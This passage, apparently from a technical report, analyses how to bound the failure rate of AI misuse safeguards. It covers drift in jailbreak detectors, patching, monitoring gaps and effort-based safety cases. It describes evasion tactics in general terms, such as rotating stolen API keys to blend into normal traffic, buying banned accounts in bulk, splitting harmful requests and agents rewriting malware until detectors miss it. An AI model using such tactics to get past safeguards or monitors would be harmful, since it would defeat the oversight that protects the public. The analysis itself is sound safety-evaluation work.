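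The 50 demands alone supported an upper bound of 8.8% on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The assessor's prior beliefs account for most of the improvement to 0.057%. In nuclear engineering, such beliefs can rest on a simple design and extensive analysis of the code. For a stack of AI safeguards, they would have to rest mainly on tests with fixed attack sets and red-team exercises, which don't support 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005 against attackers who adapt.

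The bound also never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs, because the assessor has not specified how the probability is spread below that value. An assessor who sees a real chance that the system has no faults can get a lower bound. If that chance is 50%, the last figure in the row for 50 demands drops to 0.00032. Assuming such a chance may be reasonable for a small program with a formal proof of correctness, but it would be hard to defend for AI safeguards, since the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested.

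### Clusters, coarse logs and uncertain use

The calculation above, like the zero-failure test, relies on a constant pfd and independent demands. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* lists changes in the operational profile as a major challenge for all arguments from past use.

*Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving vehicles, where a demand might be a single trip. A company can begin with limited use, and each stage without an accident supports a stronger prediction for the next. An AI developer can likewise start with a few trusted customers, but they are unlikely to attack the safeguards, so their record is weak evidence about what will happen when anyone can open an account.

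Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, deal with dependent demands. Their model adds a number λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If p is the pfd, the chance of surviving n demands becomes

(1−p) · [1 − (1−λ) · p / (1−p)]ⁿ⁻¹

Setting λ = p gives the usual formula for independent demands. If the pfd is 1% and λ is 0.999, failures come in runs of 1,000 on average, with gaps of about 99,000 demands. Such a system has about a 94.5% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test for a pfd of 10⁻³, although its pfd is ten times too high. If its failures were independent, it would practically never pass.

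Attackers who exploit a hole until someone closes it would produce runs of successful misuse. Salako and Zhao let assessors state how strongly they suspect that failures depend on one another in this way, then use the least favourable prior consistent with that suspicion. In their example of a nuclear protection system, assuming independence could make the result extremely optimistic. Their method still requires the long-run probability of failure on demand to be constant, and assessors of AI safeguards would have to state how likely runs of successful misuse are.

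Logs can also leave out important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study classifiers that decide whether a self-driving car should intervene. These classifiers can intervene needlessly or miss a danger, and some logs record that an error occurred but not which kind. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI developer whose log doesn't distinguish false refusals from missed attacks would face the same problem.

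Salako and Muhammad also point out that if a car brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that it needed to brake. The same problem applies to every blocked request. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on their model. Salako and Muhammad's results assume that the labels in the log are correct, and they say that they have not modelled uncertainty about those labels.

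The mix of inputs may itself be uncertain. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) assess systems made of several language models and use a range for each category's share of demands. If m of M logged demands fall into a category, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight given to prior belief. Their case study had no usage log. Three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, and the researchers assumed that 20% of demands would concern chemicals with only one statement. They obtained a range of possible pfds for a majority vote of the models. Letting the 20% vary from 5% to 35% widened this range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

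This is better than assuming the mix is known exactly, but it treats the log as a sample of future use. With s = 2, a category that never appears among 1,000 logged demands gets an expected share of at most 0.2%. If attackers discover that the category works, it could make up most of next week's harmful requests.

### A bound on drift

A simple calculation shows how much a few unfamiliar inputs can matter. Suppose a system has a pfd of p on the mix for which there is evidence, and later a share ε of demands comes from somewhere nobody has tested. The other demands still fail at rate p. The untested ones fail at an unknown rate, which can't be more than 1. Therefore

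new pfd ≤ (1−ε) · p + ε

| Original pfd | 0.01% untested | 0.1% untested | 1% untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |

If 1% of inputs are untested, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or even 10⁻⁶ on the tested inputs supports an overall claim of only about 10⁻². Further work on the tested inputs therefore hardly changes what the developer can claim.

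The formula is the same as the one for an assessor's doubt, with ε in place of x. A 1% chance that the original claim is badly wrong raises the upper bound as much as a 1% share of untested inputs does. The actual pfd can be lower than the bound. If a system missed 53% of the new inputs, as the rule layer in Yang's experiment did on unfamiliar actions, its pfd would rise to about 0.5%.

Bishop and Povyakalo get a sharper bound for changes in how often known types of demand occur. If a system passes nᵢ tests of type i without a failure, and that type later makes up a share pᵢ of demands, the pfd is at most

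max over i of (pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

at confidence 1−α. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five types, which supports a pfd of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. Only six of those tests are of the rarest type. If its share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the formula gives 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040.

The simple drift argument would allow a pfd of about 0.1 for the same change. The exact bound is lower because six successful tests show, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on at most 39% of demands of that type, and 10.2% of 39% is 0.040. With no tests of that type, all of its demands might fail, so Bishop and Povyakalo's method offers no advantage over the drift argument for an attack that nobody has thought of.

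Their remedy is to run extra tests of rare types of demand. Another 300 tests of the rarest type would reduce the bound from 0.040 to 0.0022. With 300 more tests of every type, the original figure of 0.001 would still hold if any type's share rose by up to ten percentage points. Such testing is practical for a reactor, where engineers can list the kinds of fault. If attackers can choose any one type and send only that, supporting a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests of each type. Even then, the tests of each type must be a fair sample of the demands of that type that attackers will send.

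### How fast jailbreak detectors go out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured drift in practice with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

The drift bound implies that at least 5.3% of the jailbreaks at the end were unlike those of the first month. The real share was probably much higher, because the detector could recognise many new jailbreaks by their resemblance to old ones.

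Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, using human labels for all the new prompts in one version and the detector's own verdicts as labels in another. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts.

| Labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Weekly, with its own labels | Weekly, with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
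| One month | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Retraining on its own labels could keep the detector up to date at no further labelling cost if it started with a month of labelled data. This works when new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the current version to detect most of them. With only a week of initial data and monthly retraining on its own labels, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, hardly better than with no retraining.

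The regularly retrained detector did much worse on sudden changes. When the researchers tested it on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its data, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, among prompts that produced harmful answers. A separate method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, replaces the harmful question with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. This finds jailbreaks by their effect, but only after the model has given at least one harmful answer.

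The dataset probably makes drift look more manageable than it is under attack. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. They had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they used votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks, to simulate 3,000 of the 3,900 examples. Those 3,000 examples contain only 76 different jailbreaks, so a detector that learns one can recognise dozens of later uses. The figures of 0.2% and 5.5% describe public, handwritten jailbreaks in 2023, and drift in 2026 may be faster or slower.

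### What changed in 2026

Developers' reports on misuse rarely give failure rates, but they show the kinds of change that could make a rate out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign, probably run by a state, in which AI agents did much of the work on their own. By August 2026, this method had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including criminals and a lone political activist.

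In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

The techniques changed less than the risk scores. In both halves, the typical attacker used the model for 16 techniques. Attackers shifted somewhat from writing malicious software towards working inside networks they had already entered, but the most common techniques stayed much the same, so a developer who tracked only those could have concluded that the profile was stable.

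Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase in risk may come from better detection. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may not be typical of all banned accounts, let alone of accounts that Anthropic never caught. The data are good evidence that the observed mix changed, but we can't infer from them how much the true mix changed.

Attackers' aims change too. One Russian-speaking group had been stealing data from hotel booking and financial platforms for profit. It then targeted AI companies in a failed attempt to get access to an unreleased Claude model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices. Others criticised US tariffs and appeared linked to a network spreading false claims about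 a ChatGPT data leak. The posts attracted little attention, but a test set written a year earlier might well have contained nothing like them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different steps. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a failure. A person could commit fraud using a harmless-looking program written by one model and a message translated by another, yet each developer's log may contain only acceptable answers.

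### How misuse differs from ordinary drift

Attackers look for inputs that a safeguard misses, while ordinary users who change their habits have no reason to favour them. Suppose the pfd is 10⁻⁴ on familiar requests, and 1% of requests are new. If the safeguard misses 5% of the new requests, the overall pfd rises to about 0.0006. If attackers selected the new requests because they get past the safeguard, it misses all of them, and the overall pfd rises to about 0.01. That is the limit set by the drift bound, and about 17 times the pfd with ordinary users.

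Selection also happens without a skilled attacker. People try many prompts and keep those that work. On JailbreakChat, users voted for jailbreaks that worked, and the site listed the most popular ones first. A newcomer could pick one from the top of the list without knowing why it worked.

A single discovery can lead to many failures. Piet and colleagues describe the process as discovery followed by adoption on a larger scale. Suppose one person uses a new jailbreak once in the first week, and the number of uses doubles every week. If the developer stops it after ten weeks, it will have succeeded 1,023 times, compared with 255 if the developer stops it after eight. A pfd measured before the discovery can't include how fast the jailbreak spreads or how fast the developer responds.

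Automation makes reuse faster. After breaking into one AI company's test environment, the Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the group found one method that worked and repeated it with small adjustments. These were attacks on computer systems, not jailbreaks, but a working jailbreak is at least as easy to copy as a method like this.

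A developer can respond only to misuse that it notices, and attackers try to avoid being noticed. One activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's software switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic eventually caught this attacker, but a more careful one might leave a year of records that look like ordinary customer use.

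The effect on a reliability claim is easy to calculate if one knows how often reviewers notice a failure. If they notice a share d of failures, independently of one another, a log with no known failures only limits the product of d and the pfd. In the 4,603-demand test, a clean result supports

pfd < 0.001 / d

If reviewers notice one failure in ten, the test supports a pfd of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and if they notice one in a hundred, it supports only 0.1. The developer would also need to know the number of demands, which includes the harmful requests that nobody recognised as harmful.

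For AI misuse, d is usually unknown. A developer could estimate it by planting test attacks in ordinary traffic and counting how many the reviewers find, but this works only for attacks that the developer knows how to write. d is also likely to be lowest for the most important failures, because the monitoring program may miss the same attacks that the safeguards miss. Harm in the outside world doesn't reliably reveal failures missing from the log, because a company that loses its customer data to hackers may never learn which AI model they used.

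### Patching and the loss of evidence

A developer can reply that a system doesn't have to stay unchanged to be useful, since antivirus products never have. Piet and colleagues show that regular updates can keep a detector's miss rate at around 0.3%, compared with an average of about 4% without them. Anthropic reports using what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. On this view, the developer should promise to find and fix weaknesses quickly, and users should judge it by how well it does so.

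This is a good argument for patching, and it would be absurd for a developer to refuse to patch in order to preserve its test record. But a strict assessor would restart the count after each patch, as for repaired reactor software. Suppose a developer sees 100 genuine harmful requests a week and patches every week. Each version can then block at most 100 requests before the next patch, which supports a pfd below 4.5% at 99% confidence. Collecting 4,603 requests would take 46 weeks, longer than the nine months over which Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector went out of date.

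Starting from zero after every patch may be too strict, since most patches change only a small part of a system. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying evidence over to a new version when there is reason to think it is an improvement. For example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the patched version still has a pfd of at most 0.0005. Under conservative Bayesian inference, the upper bound on the probability that the next demand fails starts at about 0.05 and drops to 0.0007 after 100 demands without a failure. At 100 harmful requests a week, the developer would reverse most of the patch's effect on the bound in a week.

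That recovery assumes that the 100 requests are independent and come from the same mix that the system will meet later. This is a poor assumption in the week after a patch, because many of the harmful requests will come from people still trying the jailbreak that the developer has just closed. The patched system blocks them all, but a hundred copies of one closed jailbreak provide little more evidence than a single test. Other attackers are looking for something new, and their requests appear in the log as failures only if somebody notices them.

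The 95% confidence that the patch did no harm also needs support, because retraining can make a detector worse. When Piet and colleagues saved computation by retraining a detector on only the tenth of the data it was least certain about, it missed 3.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for a detector they never retrained. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that every update helps. Developers also deliberately loosen safeguards in some updates to reduce false refusals, so they can't argue that each new version is at least as strict as the last.

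Attackers can also speed up this cycle. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could in theory get past new detections faster than defenders can deploy them. If attackers did the same with a misuse classifier, the developer would have even less time to collect evidence about each version.

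The more often a developer patches, the more its claim has to be about the patching process. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends continuously monitoring the main quantities behind a reliability claim and updating the argument as they change. For AI safeguards, these would include how long holes stay open and how many people use them while they are open. A developer can measure both only for the holes it finds, so one with poor monitoring could appear to close every hole within days. A claim limited to the next month would depend less on old data than one for the whole life of the model.

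## Safety cases that count attacker effort instead of failures per demand

A developer who patches every week needs a claim that still holds after each patch. The developer could state how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and argue that few people who want to cause harm will do that much. This argument belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument's central measure, attacker effort, comes from computer security research in the early 1990s.

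### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed a similar measure for resistance to attack: the effort an attacker spends, which combines working time, money, skill and experience. They argued that time alone doesn't work because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort also covers cases that time measures poorly. An attacker may practise for months on a different computer before touching the target, and a bribe takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger.

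If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security counterpart of a reliability function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort e. In the simplest case, the effort E needed for a successful attack follows an exponential distribution, so an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of success in each further hour of effort. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt this. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which makes success less likely over time, but they also learn from failed attempts, which makes it more likely. The two effects might cancel out, but nobody had the data to tell. Some systems might even withstand unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would not approach zero as e grows.

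The distribution of the effort needed for a breach, E, matters as well as its average. Suppose a breach takes 100 hours on average, and 1,000 people spend ten hours each. If E is exponentially distributed, about 95 of them succeed. If every attacker needs exactly 100 hours, because the work consists of learning how the system behaves, none of them do. When a developer reports only the average, readers can't tell whether many casual attackers are as dangerous as a few persistent ones.

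In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and colleagues also anticipated the main problem with failure rates for AI safeguards. They concluded that security would never have the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on, because attackers invent methods that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined, and drop methods that no longer look promising.

The paper therefore separated how likely a breach is for a given amount of effort from how much effort attackers will spend over, say, a year. An owner who wants the probability of a breach next year needs both. The paper dealt only with the first, partly because it is closer to being a property of the system, and partly because information about the second is hard to get.

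### What the students at Chalmers did

The paper called for experiments with "tame" attackers, and a pilot was already under way. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes this pilot, run by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London. Final-year students attacked a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server, which other people continued to use as normal. The students were to fill in a form before, during and after each attack, and another for each breach. Over seven weeks, 13 students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports.

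The system was easy to breach. Nine students tried restarting a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it. All nine succeeded, and seven went on to take over the file server. Six ran a password-guessing program, and four reported success. About two thirds of the methods were standard.

Measuring the effort was much harder:

- Some students counted only the time they spent at the keyboard and left out planning. Several worked on more than one attack at once and couldn't divide their hours between them.
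- One password search ran for about a day on 22 machines at once, and there was no obvious way to convert machine time into hours of human work.
- Students downloaded programs that other people had written. The hours they spent setting up a program don't reflect how much it improved their chances.
- The same method took longer for a student who had to look it up in a manual. The researchers had asked about experience beforehand, but could not turn the answers into a number.
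- Some attacks were traps that waited for another user to run a faked command, so success depended partly on what that user did.

The students also disagreed about how to count breaches. Some counted taking over a workstation and then the server as one breach, while others counted it as two. Many stopped once they controlled the server, and some were disappointed that it had been so easy. The data therefore provide little evidence about how long people persist against a system that is hard to breach, which is what a developer with good safeguards most needs to know.

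Later experiments were more encouraging. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) propose that attackers go through three phases: learning, standard attacks and innovative attacks. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few breaches in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so ordinary reliability methods might apply. This is of limited help for a well-defended AI model, because its developer has presumably blocked the standard attacks already and is more concerned about attackers who invent new ones or copy somebody who has.

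### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to answer both questions that the 1993 paper separated. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than T to the harm expected each year. The misusers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who have to work for more than two weeks to have a chance of causing large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks and daily patching.

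Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of such a project. The developer keeps these requests from the people who build the safeguards, because they might otherwise tune the safeguards to them.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can attempt the requests in any order, word them however they like and split them into harmless-looking parts. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours anyone worked.

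The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' search and make the results erratic. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't use. In an invented example, a red-teamer works for 40 hours and would have lost 12 accounts. If replacing an account takes five hours, the total is 40 + 12 × 5 = 100 hours.

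The last step turns hours into harm. For any version of the assistant, the yearly harm is

a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for somebody who invests t. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for the assistant with its safeguards. The difference is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong success curve, but the text makes the intended one clear.)

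Safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. Suppose that a novice makes Q requests a day, and that getting r of them past the safeguards takes E(r) days of extra work. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

If a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, the project takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards adds ten days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would otherwise have had on day 20. The safeguards reduce harm because some people give up during the extra days.

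### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a single project length instead of the curves. Each year, 200 people consider a harmful project. It takes 100 hours with an unprotected assistant, 200 hours with a safeguarded one, and 300 hours with no assistant. Of those who persist to the end, 1% succeed, and each success causes $1 billion of damage.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Assistant with safeguards |
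|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Share who persist | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| People who persist | 4 | 80 | 10 |
| Expected successes a year | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm a year | $40 million | $800 million | $100 million |
| Harm added by the assistant | none | $760 million | $60 million |

If T is $100 million a year, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. This conclusion depends on 100 hours of extra work deterring seven out of eight of the people who would otherwise have persisted, and it can hold even if the safeguards fail to stop most requests.

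How attackers react to the extra work is the least certain input. If 15% persisted instead of 5%, the assistant would add $260 million a year, well over the limit, even though the red team's results would be the same. A developer can pay people to attack a model and time them, but it can't easily find out how long would-be terrorists are prepared to work. The estimate in the example safety case comes from a survey of experts. Leaving this input out would not solve the problem, because draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also treats malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints as part of misuse risk.

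In this example, delaying misusers by more than 200 hours would bring no further benefit, because they would do better to work without the assistant. The formulas above assume instead that people keep making the same requests however long evasion takes, so with a very long delay, the calculated harm would be lower with the assistant than without it. A developer could correct this by using the chance of success without the assistant as a minimum.

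### When somebody publishes a way through

Suppose that somebody now posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. The extra 100 hours shrink to almost nothing, and the share who persist goes back to 40%. While the jailbreak works, the assistant adds harm at a rate of $760 million a year instead of $60 million. If jailbreaks are open for d days in a year, and harm follows at once, the yearly total in millions of dollars is

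60 + 700 · d / 365

This exceeds the limit of $100 million once d is more than about 21 days. The table assumes four such jailbreaks a year.

| Days to notice each jailbreak | Days to close it | Days open in a year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | $91 million |
| 2 | 14 | 64 | $183 million |
| 30 | 2 | 128 | $305 million |
| 60 | 30 | 360 | $750 million |

In the third row, nearly $270 million of the total comes from the days when a jailbreak is open. Perfect safeguards on all the other days would save only about $40 million. The 100 hours that the red team measured hardly matter here, and the claim depends on how fast the developer notices and closes each jailbreak.

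Clymer and colleagues build this into the safety case through three policies. The developer tests before release and releases only if the estimated harm is below T. It keeps the red team working after release, with access to social media and black markets where jailbreaks might appear. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer corrects the problem within a month, restricting access if nothing else works.

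To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices need time to finish their projects, so harm doesn't jump immediately, unlike in the table. With the example settings, harm takes three months to exceed the limit. The delay would be much shorter for a threat that needs only a few days of work, such as some cyberattacks. They leave such threats as an open problem.

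The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts only when it notices the danger, so it has about two months to notice. That is ample time for a jailbreak posted on a public forum, but a small group could keep one secret for longer.

### Four claims under test

The finished safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above T. The claims below it are that novices on the studied route are the only serious danger, that the safeguards and policies keep this danger below T, and that the developer will keep both in place. Four of the claims further down correspond closely to the conditions for testing a reactor's shutdown system.

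| Claim | Evidence in the example | Reactor counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The red team is at least as able as real novices | Hiring for skill, high pay, equal access to tools | Test demands are at least as hard as real ones |
| The requests represent what misusers would ask | Expert judgement | Test demands follow the operational profile |
| The developer can bound risk a month ahead | Simulated collapse of the safeguards | The profile stays the same after the test |
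| Times measured separately combine as assumed | Separate ban test, expert judgement | Channels fail independently |

The first three are assumptions about an operational profile in another form. The fourth is the old problem of combining layers.

One claim in the example is that red-teamers are more competent on average than individual novices. This seems achievable, since the developer can hire people with a record of breaking safeguards. But the public is much larger than the red team, so it may still be more likely to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding one in 100 hours, and each of 50,000 curious users has only a 0.01% chance. The red team then has an 18% chance of finding one, while the users have a more than 99% chance. Most of these users mean no harm, but a malicious novice can copy what they post.

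Clymer and colleagues recognise this, which is why they want the red team to keep looking for other people's jailbreaks after release. The claim about average ability therefore supports an estimate of how long a novice working alone would need, but not of when the first jailbreak will appear. The two can be very different, as when outside experts broke a system that had survived 569,000 bounty queries.

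According to the example's guidance, the share of requests from each stage of a project should match what a malicious user would produce. This mix of requests is an operational profile, and experts have to guess it. Letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests adds some caution, because real misusers need answers in a particular order.

Treating requests as interchangeable is less cautious. A novice might get 55 of 60 answers from textbooks or a less capable model and need the protected assistant for only five. The relevant time is then the time to get those five answers. If they are easy to extract, the curve for 60 requests will greatly overstate the delay. One of the six assumptions that Clymer and colleagues list behind their model is that novices make the same requests in the same order. They acknowledge that some of the six are false, but say that a developer can make all of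 them conservative.

The most original part of the argument is how it covers the month ahead. A reactor assessor has to assume that next month's demands will resemble last month's. The developer doesn't have to predict the next jailbreak, because the simulation treats the safeguards as having failed completely and estimates only how quickly harm would follow.

A safety case that counts attacker effort still depends on predictions about attackers. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their spacing. A jailbreak that makes the news may well attract people who had never considered a harmful project, and if the number of attempts doubled, new harm would build up about twice as fast. The three months also depend on how long novices take, which is again an expert estimate. The developer therefore still needs the stable profile, but for a shorter time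 and for fewer quantities.

The hypothetical 100-hour delay included 60 hours for replacing 12 banned accounts one after another. An attacker who expects bans could buy all 12 accounts from one seller in five hours, which would cut the delay to 45 hours. If 20% of would-be misusers were willing to spend the 145 hours that the project would then take, the assistant would add $360 million of harm a year instead of $60 million. This could happen even if both tests were correct, because the mistake is in adding their results. Combining the results of Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate attacks on seven safeguards likewise gave too low a forecast for several of the stacks built from those safeguards.

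Patching raises a similar difficulty. The example developer patches every 24 hours in real use, but in the test it also patches whenever a red-teamer has fulfilled three requests, so it repairs the tested system faster than the deployed one. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because their hypothetical experts judge that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could save up questions and ask 50 in one night, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

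Many of the lower-level claims cite expert judgement as their evidence, including the claim that the harm model's settings are cautious. Combining cautious guesses can also make an evaluation too conservative, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such an evaluation may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain settings, but still think it is better than having no model. The worked example supports this view in at least one way, because it makes clear which guesses a critic should challenge.

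### What institutions ask for and what developers claim

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose staff worked on the example, had already published a more general procedure, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. In its five steps, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The evidence can come from red-team exercises, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and AISI recommends showing the result to outside reviewers.

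This procedure is easier to follow than the full safety case because it doesn't require a figure for expected harm. For the same reason, two developers could follow all five steps and still disagree about how much protection is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to decide this, by linking a threshold on measured effort to a level of risk. It adds that there are other ways, such as making society more resistant to the harm.

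Google DeepMind takes a position between the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model can, the developer needs a case based on red-teaming. The red team looks for assumptions in the safety argument and searches for inputs that prove them wrong. For example, the argument might assume that a classifier will notice questions about a certain step in making a weapon.

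Shah and colleagues express more doubt than the example safety case does that a red team matches real attackers, who may put in far more effort. They would compensate by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening the safeguards during the test. Both methods are sensible, but nobody knows how much extra attacker effort they make up for. If experts take 20 hours to break a loosened classifier, we can't infer how many hours the real one would take. Nor do we know how many people without inside knowledge would equal one expert who has it.

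They also say that existing methods can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Turning test results into a number that determines whether to release a model is, they say, "underdeveloped". The example safety case, published a month later, proposed a way to do this, though its numbers were illustrative.

Developers' own claims are mostly less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, criticises one policy for describing its safeguard tests only in general terms and as "potential". One of the quoted tests requires monitors to catch harmful behaviour by AI agents at a "high" rate but gives no figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers also vary widely in how much they disclose about their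 safeguards.

Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5's safeguards to hold out against top experts for several days. This claim is at least roughly numerical, and a red team can prove it wrong. But it doesn't include a probability of holding out that long, or relate those days to how many people would give up and how much harm they would otherwise have caused. In the terms of the 1993 paper, it covers how breaches depend on effort but not how much effort attackers will spend.

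Outside testers have started to measure attacker effort in dollars. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for different models and kinds of harm. Where the search finds none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. The reasoning is similar to that of the zero-failure test. If 1,000 random attempts at $1 each all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 0.46% with 99% confidence, so the average cost of finding a jailbreak this way is at least about $218.

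The leaderboard also shows a limit of any safety case that covers a single model. Some safeguards were hard to break and others failed quickly with little effort, so a misuser blocked by one model could look for another. If an equally capable model takes an hour to jailbreak, adding 100 hours of work to jailbreaking the first will prevent hardly any harm. The first developer's safety case can still be correct that its assistant adds no harm, because misusers would have had the other model anyway. But the total harm is as high as if neither model had safeguards.

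### Is effort a steadier unit?

Effort has two advantages over failures per demand as a measure. The share of attacks that succeed depends on how heavily people use a hole after somebody has found it, but the effort that the first breach took does not. Effort also distinguishes between systems that have the same worst-case failure rate. That rate is 1 for any deterministic stack with a gap, whether an expert needs ten minutes or seven hours to find it.

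Effort is also easier to connect to decisions. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that people in cryptography already compare the cost of breaking a code with the value of the data it protects. A developer can likewise compare the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards with the time the model's help would save.

The main objection is that the effort needed for an attack can fall sharply while the system stays the same. A jailbreak that took weeks to find may take the next person a minute to copy. Automation can also reduce the effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that takes a skilled person 100 hours might then take a novice with the right program one night and a few hundred dollars of computing. The researchers at Chalmers ran into this problem on a small scale when students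 downloaded in minutes a password guesser that somebody else had spent far longer writing.

A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts would not change when such a tool appeared. That makes it a more stable unit than attacker effort, but it is stable because it does not measure the change in effort, which is what matters.

For an attacker who searches at random, effort and failures per demand are nearly the same measure. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p, where p is the system's probability of failure on demand for the inputs this attacker tries. Effort therefore depends on the attacker's profile, as the failure rate does, and also on the cost of an attempt. Cheaper computing lowers c, and better methods raise p. The attacker must learn from each attempt for effort to capture something that a failure rate per attempt leaves out.

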